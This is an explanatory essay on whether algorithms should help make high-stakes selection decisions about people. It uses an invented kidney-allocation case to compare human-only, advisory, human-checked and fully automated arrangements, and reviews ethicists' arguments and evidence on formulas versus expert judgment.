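# Should algorithms share in ethical decisions about people? Human-only, semi-automated and better or worse automated selection

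## What does it mean to hand part of an ethical decision to an algorithm?

High-stakes selection means choosing which people receive or lose something very important, such as an organ, their liberty, a job or a welfare benefit. Hospitals, courts, employers and welfare offices do this every day, and many now use a decision algorithm for part of it. A decision algorithm is a fixed procedure, written by hand or learned from data, that scores, ranks or chooses among people. Many ethicists object that humans should make at least some of these choices. A common reply is that institutions will adopt the algorithms regardless, so the remaining choice is between more and less ethical ones, perhaps with people keeping some of the steps. Judging either position requires knowing what the steps are, and a small invented case is enough to show them.

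### One kidney and two patients

A hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who could receive it. Ada is 35 and has waited one year. Her doctors expect a transplant to give her 14 more years of life. Ben is 58, has waited six years and is clearly sicker. He would gain about 8 years.

How many years each patient would gain is a hard question, but a factual one, and records of later patients may show that the doctors were wrong. Whether Ada's six extra years outweigh Ben's sickness and his longer wait is a question of value, which no follow-up study will settle. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish diagnosis, a medical matter, from allocation, which is about who should get a scarce, life-saving resource.

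The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the organ allocation rules for the United States, works with three principles. In OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*, utility means the greatest net benefit to the community, equity means a fair pattern in who gets the benefits, and respect for autonomy includes making the rules transparent to the patients who live under them. Utility favours Ada, while equity, on most readings, favours Ben. It is harder to say how Ada's age should count. OPTN's *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* accepts that a longer life expectancy counts under utility, but holds that age itself should not restrict transplantation. Yet *Ethical Principles of Pediatric Organ Allocation*, from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network, presents an argument for favouring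 the young: everyone passes through every age, so age differs from a trait such as race.

Ordinary people disagree about such pairs too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on 14 pairs of imaginary patients from an earlier study of human choices, posing each pair 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17% of people's answers favored the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models compared. The models seldom chose a coin flip or similar option when offered one. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. But people would still disagree, and whoever installs a procedure that always picks the same patient settles that disagreement for every future case.

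### The steps

Each step of the decision can fall to a person, to an algorithm or to some mixture of the two.

| Step | What a person can do | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Decide what the kidney is for: most years of life, rescue of the sickest, a fair turn | Simulate where each goal would lead |
| Choose and weight the criteria | Argue and vote over how much each should count | Estimate weights from past decisions or surveys |
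| Gather the facts | Examine Ada and Ben, order tests, ask questions | Pull test results and waiting times from records |
| Predict | Judge from experience how each would fare | Compute a forecast from many earlier patients |
| Rank | Put the two in order after discussion | Add up points and sort |
| Decide the case | Follow the ranking or depart from it | Allot the kidney to the top name |
| Explain | Tell Ben why he did not get it | List the factors and the points |
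| Hear an appeal | Weigh new evidence and reopen the case | Recompute with corrected data |

Suppose the hospital uses a points formula. It puts each criterion on a scale from 0 to 1: years gained divided by 20, years waited divided by 10, and a rating of how sick the patient is. Ada gets 0.70 for benefit, 0.10 for waiting and 0.30 for sickness. Ben gets 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60. The score is

100 × (weight of benefit × benefit + weight of sickness × sickness + weight of waiting × waiting),

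with weights that add up to 1. If benefit carries half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each, Ben wins by 50 points to 45. If benefit carries 70% and the others 15% each, Ada wins by 55 to 46. (With the remainder split evenly, the kidney changes hands when the weight of benefit passes four sevenths, about 57%.) No fact about either patient differs between the two runs. A new forecast can also change the result: had the doctors expected Ada to gain 17 years, she would have won under the first set of weights as well, by 52.5 to 50.

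Real weights vary just as much. In 2020, OPTN's lung committee was replacing a system that sorted patients into classes with one that adds up points. OPTN reports that an analysis of the old rules put the weight on survival after the transplant at 3%, against 81% for distance from the donor hospital. Members of the transplant community who took part in a weighting exercise gave survival 19.4%. The committee gave it 9.9% in August and 12.9% when it repeated the exercise in October. Some of these differences may come from different beliefs about lungs and distances, but a weight also reflects a judgment about how much an outcome matters, which more data cannot settle.

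The facts an algorithm uses come from people who care about the result, even though gathering them looks like the easiest step to automate. OPTN (2018) addressed the use of unnecessary medical interventions to raise a candidate's priority on the waiting list. The accompanying white paper, OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, describes a doctor's two conflicting duties, to their own patient and to the stewardship of organs that all patients need. If Ben's doctor orders a treatment that normally only the sickest patients get, the formula adds the points whether or not Ben needs it.

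Ranking patients by score can draw finer distinctions than anyone would defend. According to the Washington State Medical Association's guidelines, *Allocation of Organs and Other Scarce Medical Resources*, only very substantial differences among patients are generally ethically relevant. A formula that scored Ben at 50.1 and Ada at 50.0 would still give Ben the kidney, unless someone had set a margin within which the hospital draws lots.

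Explanation and appeal come after the choice, and a designer who thinks of the task as prediction can easily forget them. Under guidance that accompanies the American Medical Association's *Ethical Considerations in the Allocation of Organs and Other Scarce Medical Resources* (1993), doctors should explain the allocation policy to the public and to the patients who miss out. A list of points meets part of that duty. An appeal is harder, because the form may have no field for the fact that would reverse the decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Fairness and machine learning*, examines whether institutions should automate such decisions at all. It describes an automated system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one applicant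 had none because the applicant was an amputee.

### Written rules and learned rules

The hospital's points formula is already a decision algorithm, even if a nurse calculates it by hand. *Organ Transplantation*, a page for the public from the University of Missouri School of Medicine, uses "algorithms" and "formulas" interchangeably. Since the early 2000s, transplant units around the world have ranked liver patients by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses three blood tests to estimate how urgently a patient needs a liver. Britain's newer Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 characteristics of the recipient and 7 of the donor, according to Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues.

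Such formulas also contain moral judgements unrelated to prediction. Lebret (2023), in *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*, describes the kidney programme of Eurotransplant, a network through which several European countries exchange organs. Its formula combines medical compatibility with waiting time, distance and a balance between countries. It gives a bonus to children and, in every member country except Germany, to patients who once donated a kidney. The donor bonus rewards a good deed, and people chose it and wrote it into the formula without machine learning.

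MELD and the Eurotransplant formula are rule-based algorithms, which apply rules written by experts. A learned algorithm derives its rule from data, so the rule depends heavily on what the data record. Barocas and colleagues distinguish learning to copy past human decisions from learning to predict an outcome. If the hospital trained a model on the decisions of earlier transplant committees, the model would estimate whom a committee would have chosen, and Ben would do well if committees had tended to reward long waits. A model trained on earlier patients' outcomes would instead predict years gained, and the kidney would go to the patient with the higher forecast. Years gained would then be the target variable, the measurable outcome that stands in for what the hospital cares about.

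Copying the committees' past decisions avoids a quarrel over explicit weights, which Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues count as an advantage, and it treats identical patients identically. But it also copies the committees' biases, and a hospital that wanted to improve access for a neglected group would have to add a hand-written rule. Predicting a target requires the institution to state its goal, and anyone can then check how accurate the forecasts are. But factors left out of the target count only as far as they help to predict it. If the target were years gained, Ben's six years on the list would matter only as far as they helped to forecast his survival. The hospital could also combine methods, using a learned model to estimate the 14 years and the 8, and hand-written weights to balance those estimates against other factors.

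The dispute is therefore older and wider than machine learning. Institutions long ago wrote rules for hiring, lending and admissions, partly to curb arbitrary decisions by officials. Software that merely applied such rules already brought rigid forms, programmers who misread the policy, and decisions nobody seemed to answer for. Barocas and colleagues note that critics often blame machine learning for problems like these, which did not originate with it. On organ allocation, Lebret similarly concludes that in most cases algorithms extend existing risks rather than create new ones. Machine learning does add weights that no one chose and that sometimes no one can interpret. Still, hospitals were ranking patients by formula before anyone trained a model on their records, so objections to such ranking also apply to much of that earlier practice.

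### Four arrangements

Engineers have long divided decisions into parts to work out which ones a machine should take. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give designers a basis for deciding which of four classes of function to automate, and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) divides the process among a moderator, which frames the problem and moves the process along, a generator, which builds the options, and a decider, which picks one. Each can be human, automatic or mixed. Neither scheme treats explanation or appeal as a separate part, which matters little for delivery routes but a good deal for Ben. The simplest way to sort the possibilities for selection among people is by who decides each case.

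In a human-only decision, no algorithm scores, ranks or recommends. For example, a committee reads the two files, debates them, and gives the kidney to Ben. A committee that starts from MELD scores is already using an algorithm, so human-only decisions about livers have probably been uncommon for some twenty years.

An algorithm can advise. The committee sees "Ada 55, Ben 46", considers what the numbers leave out, and chooses. Nothing happens until it does.

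An algorithm can decide with human checks. The kidney goes to Ada unless somebody steps in, and a named person has the power and duty to check, correct or stop the result. This power and duty are called human oversight. If that person gives the kidney to Ben instead, the decision is an override, which means a departure from the algorithm's recommendation in one case.

The algorithm can also decide alone, with staff learning the result afterwards. People still set the goal and, in a rule-based system, the weights, so the algorithm acts alone only on the individual case. Support for going this far with organs is hard to find, even among people who run the experiments. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) states that it neither advocates nor endorses using language models for real medical decisions.

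Advice and checked decisions are both hybrid procedures, and a small change in design can turn one into the other. PetroWiki, an engineering wiki, gives a revised, eight-level version of a scale by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. The scale distinguishes a computer that acts if a human approves from one that acts unless a human disapproves. If the doctor on duty is in surgery and does not answer, a system that needs approval leaves the kidney in its box, where it will not keep for long, while a system that acts unless someone objects sends it to Ada.

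Moving from advice towards full automation also changes when people make the moral choice. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that the more of the process an institution automates, the more trade-offs its analysts have to settle beforehand. A committee can leave open how much a long wait should count until it considers Ben's case, but a programmer has to set a number before Ben has joined the list.

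### Three questions that are easily confused

Arguments about algorithms in selection often mix three questions: whether the institution should automate any of the selection, which algorithm it should use if it does, and which steps people should keep. Answering one need not settle the others. Someone may think 70% is the right weight for benefit and still hold that no formula should choose between Ada and Ben. Someone else may welcome the formula but dislike the weights and want a doctor to be able to stop it.

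Barocas and colleagues want institutions to decide whether to automate before they consider whether the results are fair. In their example, making facial analysis equally accurate for all racial groups does nothing for people who fear that the authorities will use it to oppress them. Deciding whether to automate first matters less to someone who believes that institutions will adopt the technology whatever ethicists conclude.

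Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues put versions of all three questions to 172 people in Britain. Of the respondents, 69% found AI in liver allocation acceptable. An algorithm that learns from past human decisions was preferred by 41%, and one with programmed objectives by 35%, while the rest were neutral. A transplant committee should be able to override the algorithm, according to 87%, so at least 56% must have both accepted AI and wanted a committee to have that power. The study was a small online pilot, and its question about acceptability offered no human decision-maker for comparison, which the researchers concede may have raised approval.

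## Why do many ethicists want a human to decide?

Some reasons for wanting a person to choose between Ada and Ben would disappear if the formula improved. If it predicted survival badly or unfairly disadvantaged some group of patients, the hospital could try to fix it. Other objections would remain however much it improved. Suppose a transplant committee and an algorithm each consider the two patients on the same facts, and both give the kidney to Ada. Several ethicists think the hospital would still wrong Ben by leaving the choice to the algorithm, although they disagree about why.

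### Someone who bears the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, finds the wrong in what Ben's doctors owe him. She starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to make it, to understand what it means for that particular person and to take responsibility for it.
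2. An AI system may reach the right answer, but it cannot take responsibility for applying that answer to this person.
3. So people who leave such a decision to an AI system fail to respect the person it concerns, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

Susienka describes taking responsibility in this sense as bearing the moral weight, which involves more than being available for blame later. If the system ranks Ben second, his doctor makes the decision her own by thinking about the ranking, concluding that it is right in his case and telling him so. If she only tells him his rank, she is just reporting a result. Susienka applies the argument mainly to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. Unlike a self-driving car's decisions, these usually leave time for thought, so the need for speed doesn't justify leaving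 the person out.

Susienka also argues that part of human dignity lies in using one's moral capacities and in taking what John Dewey called effective responsibility for one's society. People who routinely pass hard decisions to machines use those capacities less, and may come to feel that the results have nothing to do with them. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person also has to consider whether the law behind it is good. Susienka mentions people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, the American law on returning people who had escaped from slavery. They could not have decided whether to obey it by predicting what it required.

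This argument is partly a prediction about habits, which Susienka supports with Dewey's philosophy rather than with measurements. Ben's complaint would arise the first time the hospital used the algorithm, whereas the damage to decision-makers would mostly build up as the practice spread. A society could perhaps prevent that damage by keeping some, but not all, grave decisions for people.

### Whether a machine can make a moral judgment

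Susienka assumes that AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind. Much of the argument for that assumption comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that such a weapon could not exercise moral judgment. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reduces their reasoning to three steps: a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could codify it as a complete list of principles; nobody can do that; therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

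They draw on philosophers such as John McDowell for the claim that nobody can codify morality. He held that applying a moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully someone drew it up. The caregiver assessment that recorded no foot problems for an amputee is a small example of a rule going wrong in this way.

The blog post questions whether machines need a list at all. Engineers can train a system on many sample cases and let it find a pattern that no one has written down. This reply looks stronger today than it did in 2015, because the language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested on pairs of kidney patients made choices without anyone first reducing morality to a complete set of rules. It is still unclear whether those choices should be called judgments, but the difficulty of writing a moral code is no longer proof that they shouldn't.

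Purves and colleagues also argue that even a machine that always did what morality requires would not be doing it for moral reasons. This objection applies however the machine is built. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier, whom many people would be uneasy about sending to war even if he behaved correctly. The blog post responds with a hypothetical human soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and error-prone, and picks a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no grasp of moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, insisting on the human would mean 15 more wrongful targets. Purves and colleagues accept that much better conduct by machines could outweigh their objection, so they are not arguing for an absolute ban.

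Their argument relies on just war theory, the traditional ethics of warfare, which requires soldiers to act with the right intention. Hospitals have no such doctrine, but reasons matter there too. Ben would have a complaint if the committee reached the correct result because its chairman disliked him. He would be objecting to a bad reason, though, and a formula can't dislike him. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that he also loses something when nobody has a good reason in mind at the moment of decision.

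Sparrow (2021), whom Susienka quotes, gives another reason to doubt machines: "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not." He thinks the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. A blood test has the same authority whoever reads it out, but a statement that Ben ought to accept his loss may carry more authority from someone who could suffer a similar one. This argument seems more convincing for the conversation with Ben after the decision than for the arithmetic before it.

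### Someone who answers for mistakes

Even an accurate algorithm will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it gives the kidney to Ada on a forecast of 14 years, and she dies within months. The hospital then discovers that the model relied on a quirk in old patient records. The staff followed the procedure, and the developers tested the model with reasonable care. It may be unfair to blame any of them, and blaming the model would be pointless.

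Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004, and Sparrow based a 2007 argument against autonomous weapons on it. He argued that someone must be responsible when a weapon kills a civilian, but that neither the commander nor the programmers could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon did. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. By the same reasoning, hospitals and courts should not leave grave decisions to machines whose mistakes nobody can answer for.

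The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. The weights in a points formula were chosen by a committee, who can defend or regret them, while a learned model gets its weights from data. But people at the hospital still chose to use the model. A hospital could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever its procedures produce, much as an employer answers for its staff. Ben's family might then have somebody to sue or to demand an apology from, even if no individual deserved the blame.

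When the committee and the algorithm both correctly choose Ada, there is no mistake, so there is no gap of Sparrow's kind. (Purves and colleagues also described a merit gap, in which nobody deserves praise for a machine's good conduct, but thought it much less serious.) Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the idea to correct decisions. Punishing an offender, he says, treats the offender as a rational agent who is responsible for their actions. He suggests that the fullest respect would also require the sentencer to be an agent who can take responsibility for the punishment. The designers of an AI judge would have some responsibility, but he finds it too distant and too thinly spread to replace a judge's.

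### A judgment about Ben, or about people like him

An algorithm forecasts Ben's future from patients who resemble him in the ways it records. Susienka objects that a system of this kind would judge her by facts such as her zip code and her parents' actions. She argues that someone facing a grave decision deserves a judgment about their own case, and that deciding by a statistical forecast denies them this because the forecast describes only people who are similar in limited respects. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision.

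Susienka goes further and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But that would also rule out the doctors' estimate that Ben would gain about eight years, which rests on what happened to earlier patients. A committee that refused to generalise would have little evidence to use. People generalise constantly, often from a few cases they happen to remember.

A more modest version of the complaint is easier to defend. It lets the hospital use the forecast, provided the hospital is ready to find that Ben is an exception. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging whether a rule respects this right: how far it is tailored to the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. If the forecast for Ben could easily be wrong by five years, and a refusal could kill him, the hospital has good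 reason to examine him more closely before turning him down. A film recommendation doesn't call for the same effort, because a bad one does little harm.

An algorithm may sometimes be able to treat Ben as a possible exception without a person's help. It could report how uncertain its result is, and if it reads free text, it might pick up an unusual fact from his doctor's letter. But its designers have to foresee the kind of fact that might matter, or at least include an input that could contain it. If Ben's case depends on something they never thought of, a person who can listen to him is the obvious safeguard.

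### The claims to an explanation and to a human decision

Tasioulas argues for a moral right to a human decision, based on explainability, answerability and solidarity. European data protection law already includes a version of this right.

By explainability he means that people who lose need to understand the grounds for the decision. Otherwise they cannot tell whether it followed the rules, or challenge it effectively if it did not. A machine-learning system's decision may have no explanation that even the designers understand, or only one too technical for the person affected. An explanation may also fail to justify the decision. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow. Lex Machina, a commercial system, predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that decided cases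 this way might often reach the right verdict, but nobody should lose a patent because of who represented them.

Solidarity is the relationship between two people who share the same human condition. Tasioulas illustrates it with mercy. A judge who reduces a sentence because the offender has repented can feel that, with worse luck, they might have been in the offender's place. An AI judge could be programmed to reduce the sentence by the same amount, but Tasioulas thinks the reduction would mean something different because the machine cannot feel that sympathy.

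The right could require institutions to let people opt out of an automated decision, to let them appeal it to a person, or not to automate the decision at all. Tasioulas leaves its exact scope open. It might cover imprisonment, hiring and university admission, while traffic lights may be too trivial. He gives the right more weight when a decision seriously affects someone and involves a balance of values on which reasonable people differ, as kidney allocation does. But he also suggests that it may partly be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for people. A society could respect that version of the right and still automate organ allocation if it left enough other important decisions to people.

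Despite its title, Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) rejects a general right to a human decision, so Susienka misreads him in citing him alongside Tasioulas as an advocate of one. Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right against the state and concludes that none of them justifies it: the overall accuracy of decisions, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and harmful effects on society at large. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his aim as better machines rather than human substitutes for them.

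Huq doubts that human decisions meet the standards that critics set for machines. Officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A bewildered defendant may find a criminal court as opaque as an algorithm. He argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the goal, the data and the design.

Huq also discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would rather improve the system than rely on people to correct individual cases, because appeals also introduce errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical example in which mostly wealthy parents contest their children's deservedly low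 grades and the reviewers give way, so the total number of errors rises. This is a serious argument about system design, but Taylor needed someone to look at her file, and improving the system for later applicants would not have got her the housing.

Huq does say that institutions should not use machines where nothing measurable tracks what matters, or where a decision requires ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. Weighing Ada's extra years against Ben's long wait is surely such a judgment. By Huq's standard, then, a machine may forecast the years, but people have to decide how much those years count. It is less clear whether people may decide this once, by fixing the weights in a formula, or have to decide it again for every pair of patients.

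### When the verdicts are identical

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find the idea of machines killing humans grotesque, yet struggle to explain why it should matter morally whether a soldier dies by a machine's decision or another soldier's. Some of the usual worries about autonomous weapons may apply equally to long-range weapons that people guide. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still tries to defend the intuition that something is wrong with it.

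The intuition is easier to examine away from the battlefield. Two widows receive identical letters of condolence, one from a friend and the other from a company's software. Most people would value the friend's letter more, and many would say that the other widow had missed something even if she never found out that software sent hers. So identical products can differ in value because of where they came from.

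But a letter of condolence exists only to express sympathy, whereas a kidney keeps Ada alive whoever allots it. A criminal sentence falls between the two, since it takes away a person's liberty and also expresses public condemnation. The arguments from recognition and solidarity should therefore count for more in courtrooms than in the allocation of organs. Some of the recognition that Susienka wants could also come after the decision, from a doctor who sits down with Ben, explains the result and accepts the hospital's responsibility for it. She would answer that this doctor only passes on a decision, but so does a doctor who reports the decision of a distant committee.

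### Lotteries, hurried officials and people who prefer the algorithm

Suppose the hospital finds Ada and Ben so evenly matched that it draws lots. Nobody bears the moral burden of choosing Ada over Ben, yet many people think a lottery between equal claims is fair, and they often think the same of a queue. If losing a lottery doesn't insult Ben's dignity, it is not obvious why being turned down by formula should.

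People choose to use formulas just as they choose to hold lotteries, so being able to take responsibility for that choice doesn't set lotteries apart. Susienka maintains that giving everyone an AI judge would treat them all the same and still fail to recognise them, and a lottery seems to fail in the same way. Some clinicians come close to this view. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) reports on 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington state who practised rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. One emergency physician said, "We need humans to make this decision because it's that important," and felt that breaking ties at random meant letting go of the principles behind the process.

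A better defence of lotteries is that a ranking implies Ada's claim is better than Ben's, which Ben can reasonably ask someone to justify, while a lottery implies that their claims are equally good. A ranking therefore needs more defence than a lottery. But the justification could come from the people who set the weights, so it does not follow that a person has to choose between Ada and Ben on the day.

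The objectors also have to consider what human decisions are often like. Huq points out that it can be humiliating to stand before an official who sizes people up in a few minutes, airs their faults and perhaps takes a dislike to them. An impersonal decision may protect a person's dignity better. The triage teams in Washington never met the patients. They read limited facts about each case, with names removed, and sorted the cases into five categories by chance of survival. One physician valued the team because it made the details impersonal. Another noticed that the team's judgments had become "clearer, but also colder" by the end.

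Yet an ethicist in the same study spoke of the heavy moral burden of such choices. Team members could evidently feel that burden when deciding about someone they had never seen, which suggests that feeling it does not guarantee the patient any recognition. Butler and colleagues ran simulations and interviewed 21 of the decision-makers, so their study cannot show whether real patients would have felt the difference.

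Tasioulas replies that his argument does not depend on officials behaving well today. People can explain themselves, answer for what they do and act in solidarity, so he thinks it makes sense to hope that they will, but not to hope for this from an AI system. Susienka similarly fears that turning to machines because people treat one another badly means giving up on doing better. These are good reasons to give committees more time and training, but they are less help to someone whose case comes before a tired official tomorrow. A right to a human decision would not help that person much unless it included a right to a careful decision.

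Some people would rather have the more accurate decision, even if an algorithm makes it. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself but reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even when they know that the human might make more mistakes. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they want one, for instance because human judges have treated them with prejudice.

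Letting each defendant choose could satisfy both kinds of people, but this works much less well when patients compete for a kidney. If Ada wants the formula and Ben wants the committee, the hospital can't satisfy both, because it has to compare them by a single procedure. An appeal is possible only before the surgeon operates. Tasioulas's duty to offer an opt-out therefore suits decisions about one person better than selection among several.

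If the algorithm were clearly more accurate, insisting on a human could also lead to more deaths. Most objectors allow for this. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and asks people to be honest about the moral loss. Tasioulas leaves open how much weight answerability should have in a given case. But neither says how many extra deaths or wrongful sentences they would accept to have a human decide, so their arguments cannot settle a case in which the algorithm does much better.

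### Which arrangements the objections rule out

The objections, taken as stated, apply very differently to an algorithm that advises, one that decides with human checks, and one that decides alone.

| Objection | Algorithm advises | Algorithm decides, people check | Algorithm decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody bears the moral weight | Acceptable if a person really makes the decision | Doubtful | Wrong |
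| A machine cannot judge morally | Acceptable | Acceptable if the checker can reconsider the values | Wrong, unless values fixed in advance are enough |
| Nobody answers for mistakes | Acceptable | Depends on the checker's control | Wrong for learned models, less clearly for written rules |
| The decision treats Ben as a statistic | Acceptable if people look beyond the score | Acceptable if unusual facts reach the checker | Wrong if exceptions have no way in |
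| Ben gets no adequate explanation | Wrong if the advice settles the matter and nobody can explain it | Wrong if nobody can explain the result | Acceptable if the rule is clear and open |

Susienka comes closest to condemning every arrangement in which the algorithm has much influence. She doubts that the power to override is enough to protect dignity, partly because she expects people to use it rarely. She also thinks that strong pressure on doctors and judges to rely on AI demeans their roles, which would count against some systems that officially only advise. Tasioulas similarly warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. If the committee always follows the score, Ben is in much the same position as if the algorithm had decided alone.

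The demand for an explanation does not in itself favour human decision-makers. A published points formula could meet it with no human involved in the individual case, because Ben could see his 46 points and where they came from. An opaque model might not meet it even as an adviser, if the committee followed its recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. A committee that met in private and told Ben only that it had chosen someone else would not meet it either.

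## Do algorithms select better than people do?

The fair comparison for a formula is with the decisions people would make in its place, not with perfect ones. If a hospital's formula makes a bad choice in 10 cases out of 100, and a committee would make 15, dropping the formula means five more bad choices. People who believe that Ben has a right to a human decision may accept the extra mistakes to protect that right, but they need to know roughly how many they are accepting.

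Comparing algorithms' choices with people's is hard because researchers need some way to tell which choices were bad. When the hospital weighs Ada's extra years against Ben's long wait, nothing that happens later will show whether it chose badly. Much of the best evidence therefore concerns forecasts that can be checked against later events, above all whether a defendant released before trial comes back to court.

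### Seven reasons to automate

*Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) gives seven reasons for letting AI systems make decisions with a moral component and discusses the risks of each. Conitzer does not claim that the benefits outweigh the downsides, and he wants the list to be useful to opponents of such automation as well.

| Reason | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
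| Speed | A self-driving car has to brake or swerve when cars crash in front of it | Nobody can review the decision in time, so nothing limits how bad the result can be |
| Scale | A company decides, for each of millions of users, whether to show a sensitive advertisement | Small harms add up, but people can limit them by checking samples |
| Complex optimisation | A kidney exchange matches many donors with many patients | Limited, if people compare the result with a plan of their own |
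| Better world models | A system proposes a treatment whose effects doctors predict poorly | Higher, because people cannot properly review reasons they do not understand |
| Transparency of process | An institution fixes a policy in advance for sharing out scarce medical resources | If people can overrule the result, much of the benefit goes; if they cannot, mistakes stand |
| Poor human judgment in some conditions | An application holds back an email that its drunk author may regret | Often nobody can review the decision, though sometimes another person could |
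| Cost | A government health hotline passes only some callers to its staff | Limited, if people review decisions regularly and check the important ones more often |

Speed, scale and cost can justify automation even where people would decide better. In the hotline example, Conitzer assumes that callers would be better off talking to a trained person at once. The government uses the machine because it cannot or will not pay for enough staff, and it could spend the savings on preventing illness. These reasons are weaker for Ada and Ben, since the hospital has a little time to think and makes few such choices. They are stronger for a welfare office with thousands of claims, where the alternative to an algorithm may be a rushed review or a long delay.

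Complex optimisation is more relevant to kidney exchanges, in which patients whose relatives are willing to donate but medically incompatible swap donors. If any two of 20 donor-patient pairs could swap, there would be more than 650 million ways to divide all 20 into twos. No committee can compare them all. It could choose from a computer-generated shortlist, but Conitzer points out that the computer would need some moral standard to ensure that the list included a good plan. If the software considered only the number of transplants, a plan with one transplant fewer and much fairer treatment of children might never reach the committee.

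The argument from transparency does not depend on greater accuracy either. Anyone with access to an algorithm can test it on thousands of invented patients, and nobody can bribe it, though a doctor can still exaggerate a patient's sickness in the data given to the algorithm. Conitzer notes that letting officials overrule the result makes favouritism possible again. He suggests allowing this only when a large majority of human judges agrees, which would protect the process but would be slow for a patient with an urgent and unusual case.

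The two remaining reasons are factual claims that researchers have tested. One is that machines can predict some consequences better than people can, and the other is that people judge badly in some conditions.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s. They call it clinical prediction when an expert weighs the facts by judgment, and mechanical prediction when a formula combines them the same way every time. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing the two. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts, even without modern machine learning, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. But such comparisons usually measure overall accuracy, which counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equal mistakes.

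*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, offers a simple way to think about when judges or machines should forecast better. A machine's forecast is f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and previous arrests. A judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε). U is relevant information that isn't in the database, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The functions f and g differ because people and machines combine facts differently. Judges will forecast better than the machine only if what they gain from U outweighs what they lose through noise and through combining the facts inconsistently.

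The losses seem considerable. Studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme differences between judges even when cases were randomly assigned. Some evidence also suggests that judges commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to repeat a decision after a run of similar ones. Judges also use fewer facts than they think they do. Mandeep Dhami, the psychologist who would choose an algorithm for herself, ran an experiment on bail with a colleague in 2001. A rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of the participants, and she later found the same pattern in records from two British courts. A rule that simple can work well, but it leaves little room for the individual attention that defenders of human judgment value.

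Some differences between judges reflect their values rather than mistakes. Jailing more defendants prevents some crimes but also locks up more people who would have committed none. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, a strict judge and a lenient one may agree on the risks but disagree about which error is worse. Inconsistency is easier to condemn when it comes from noise than from an honest disagreement about values.

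Laboratory comparisons of people and algorithms have had mixed results. Researchers usually give members of the public a short description of a defendant and ask whether that person will offend again. They then compare the answers with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, or of a simple statistical model. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, the volunteers did about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In later experiments, volunteers without that feedback did considerably worse. All the volunteers saw only relevant facts, neatly arranged, while a judge has to find these in a mass of police reports and statements.

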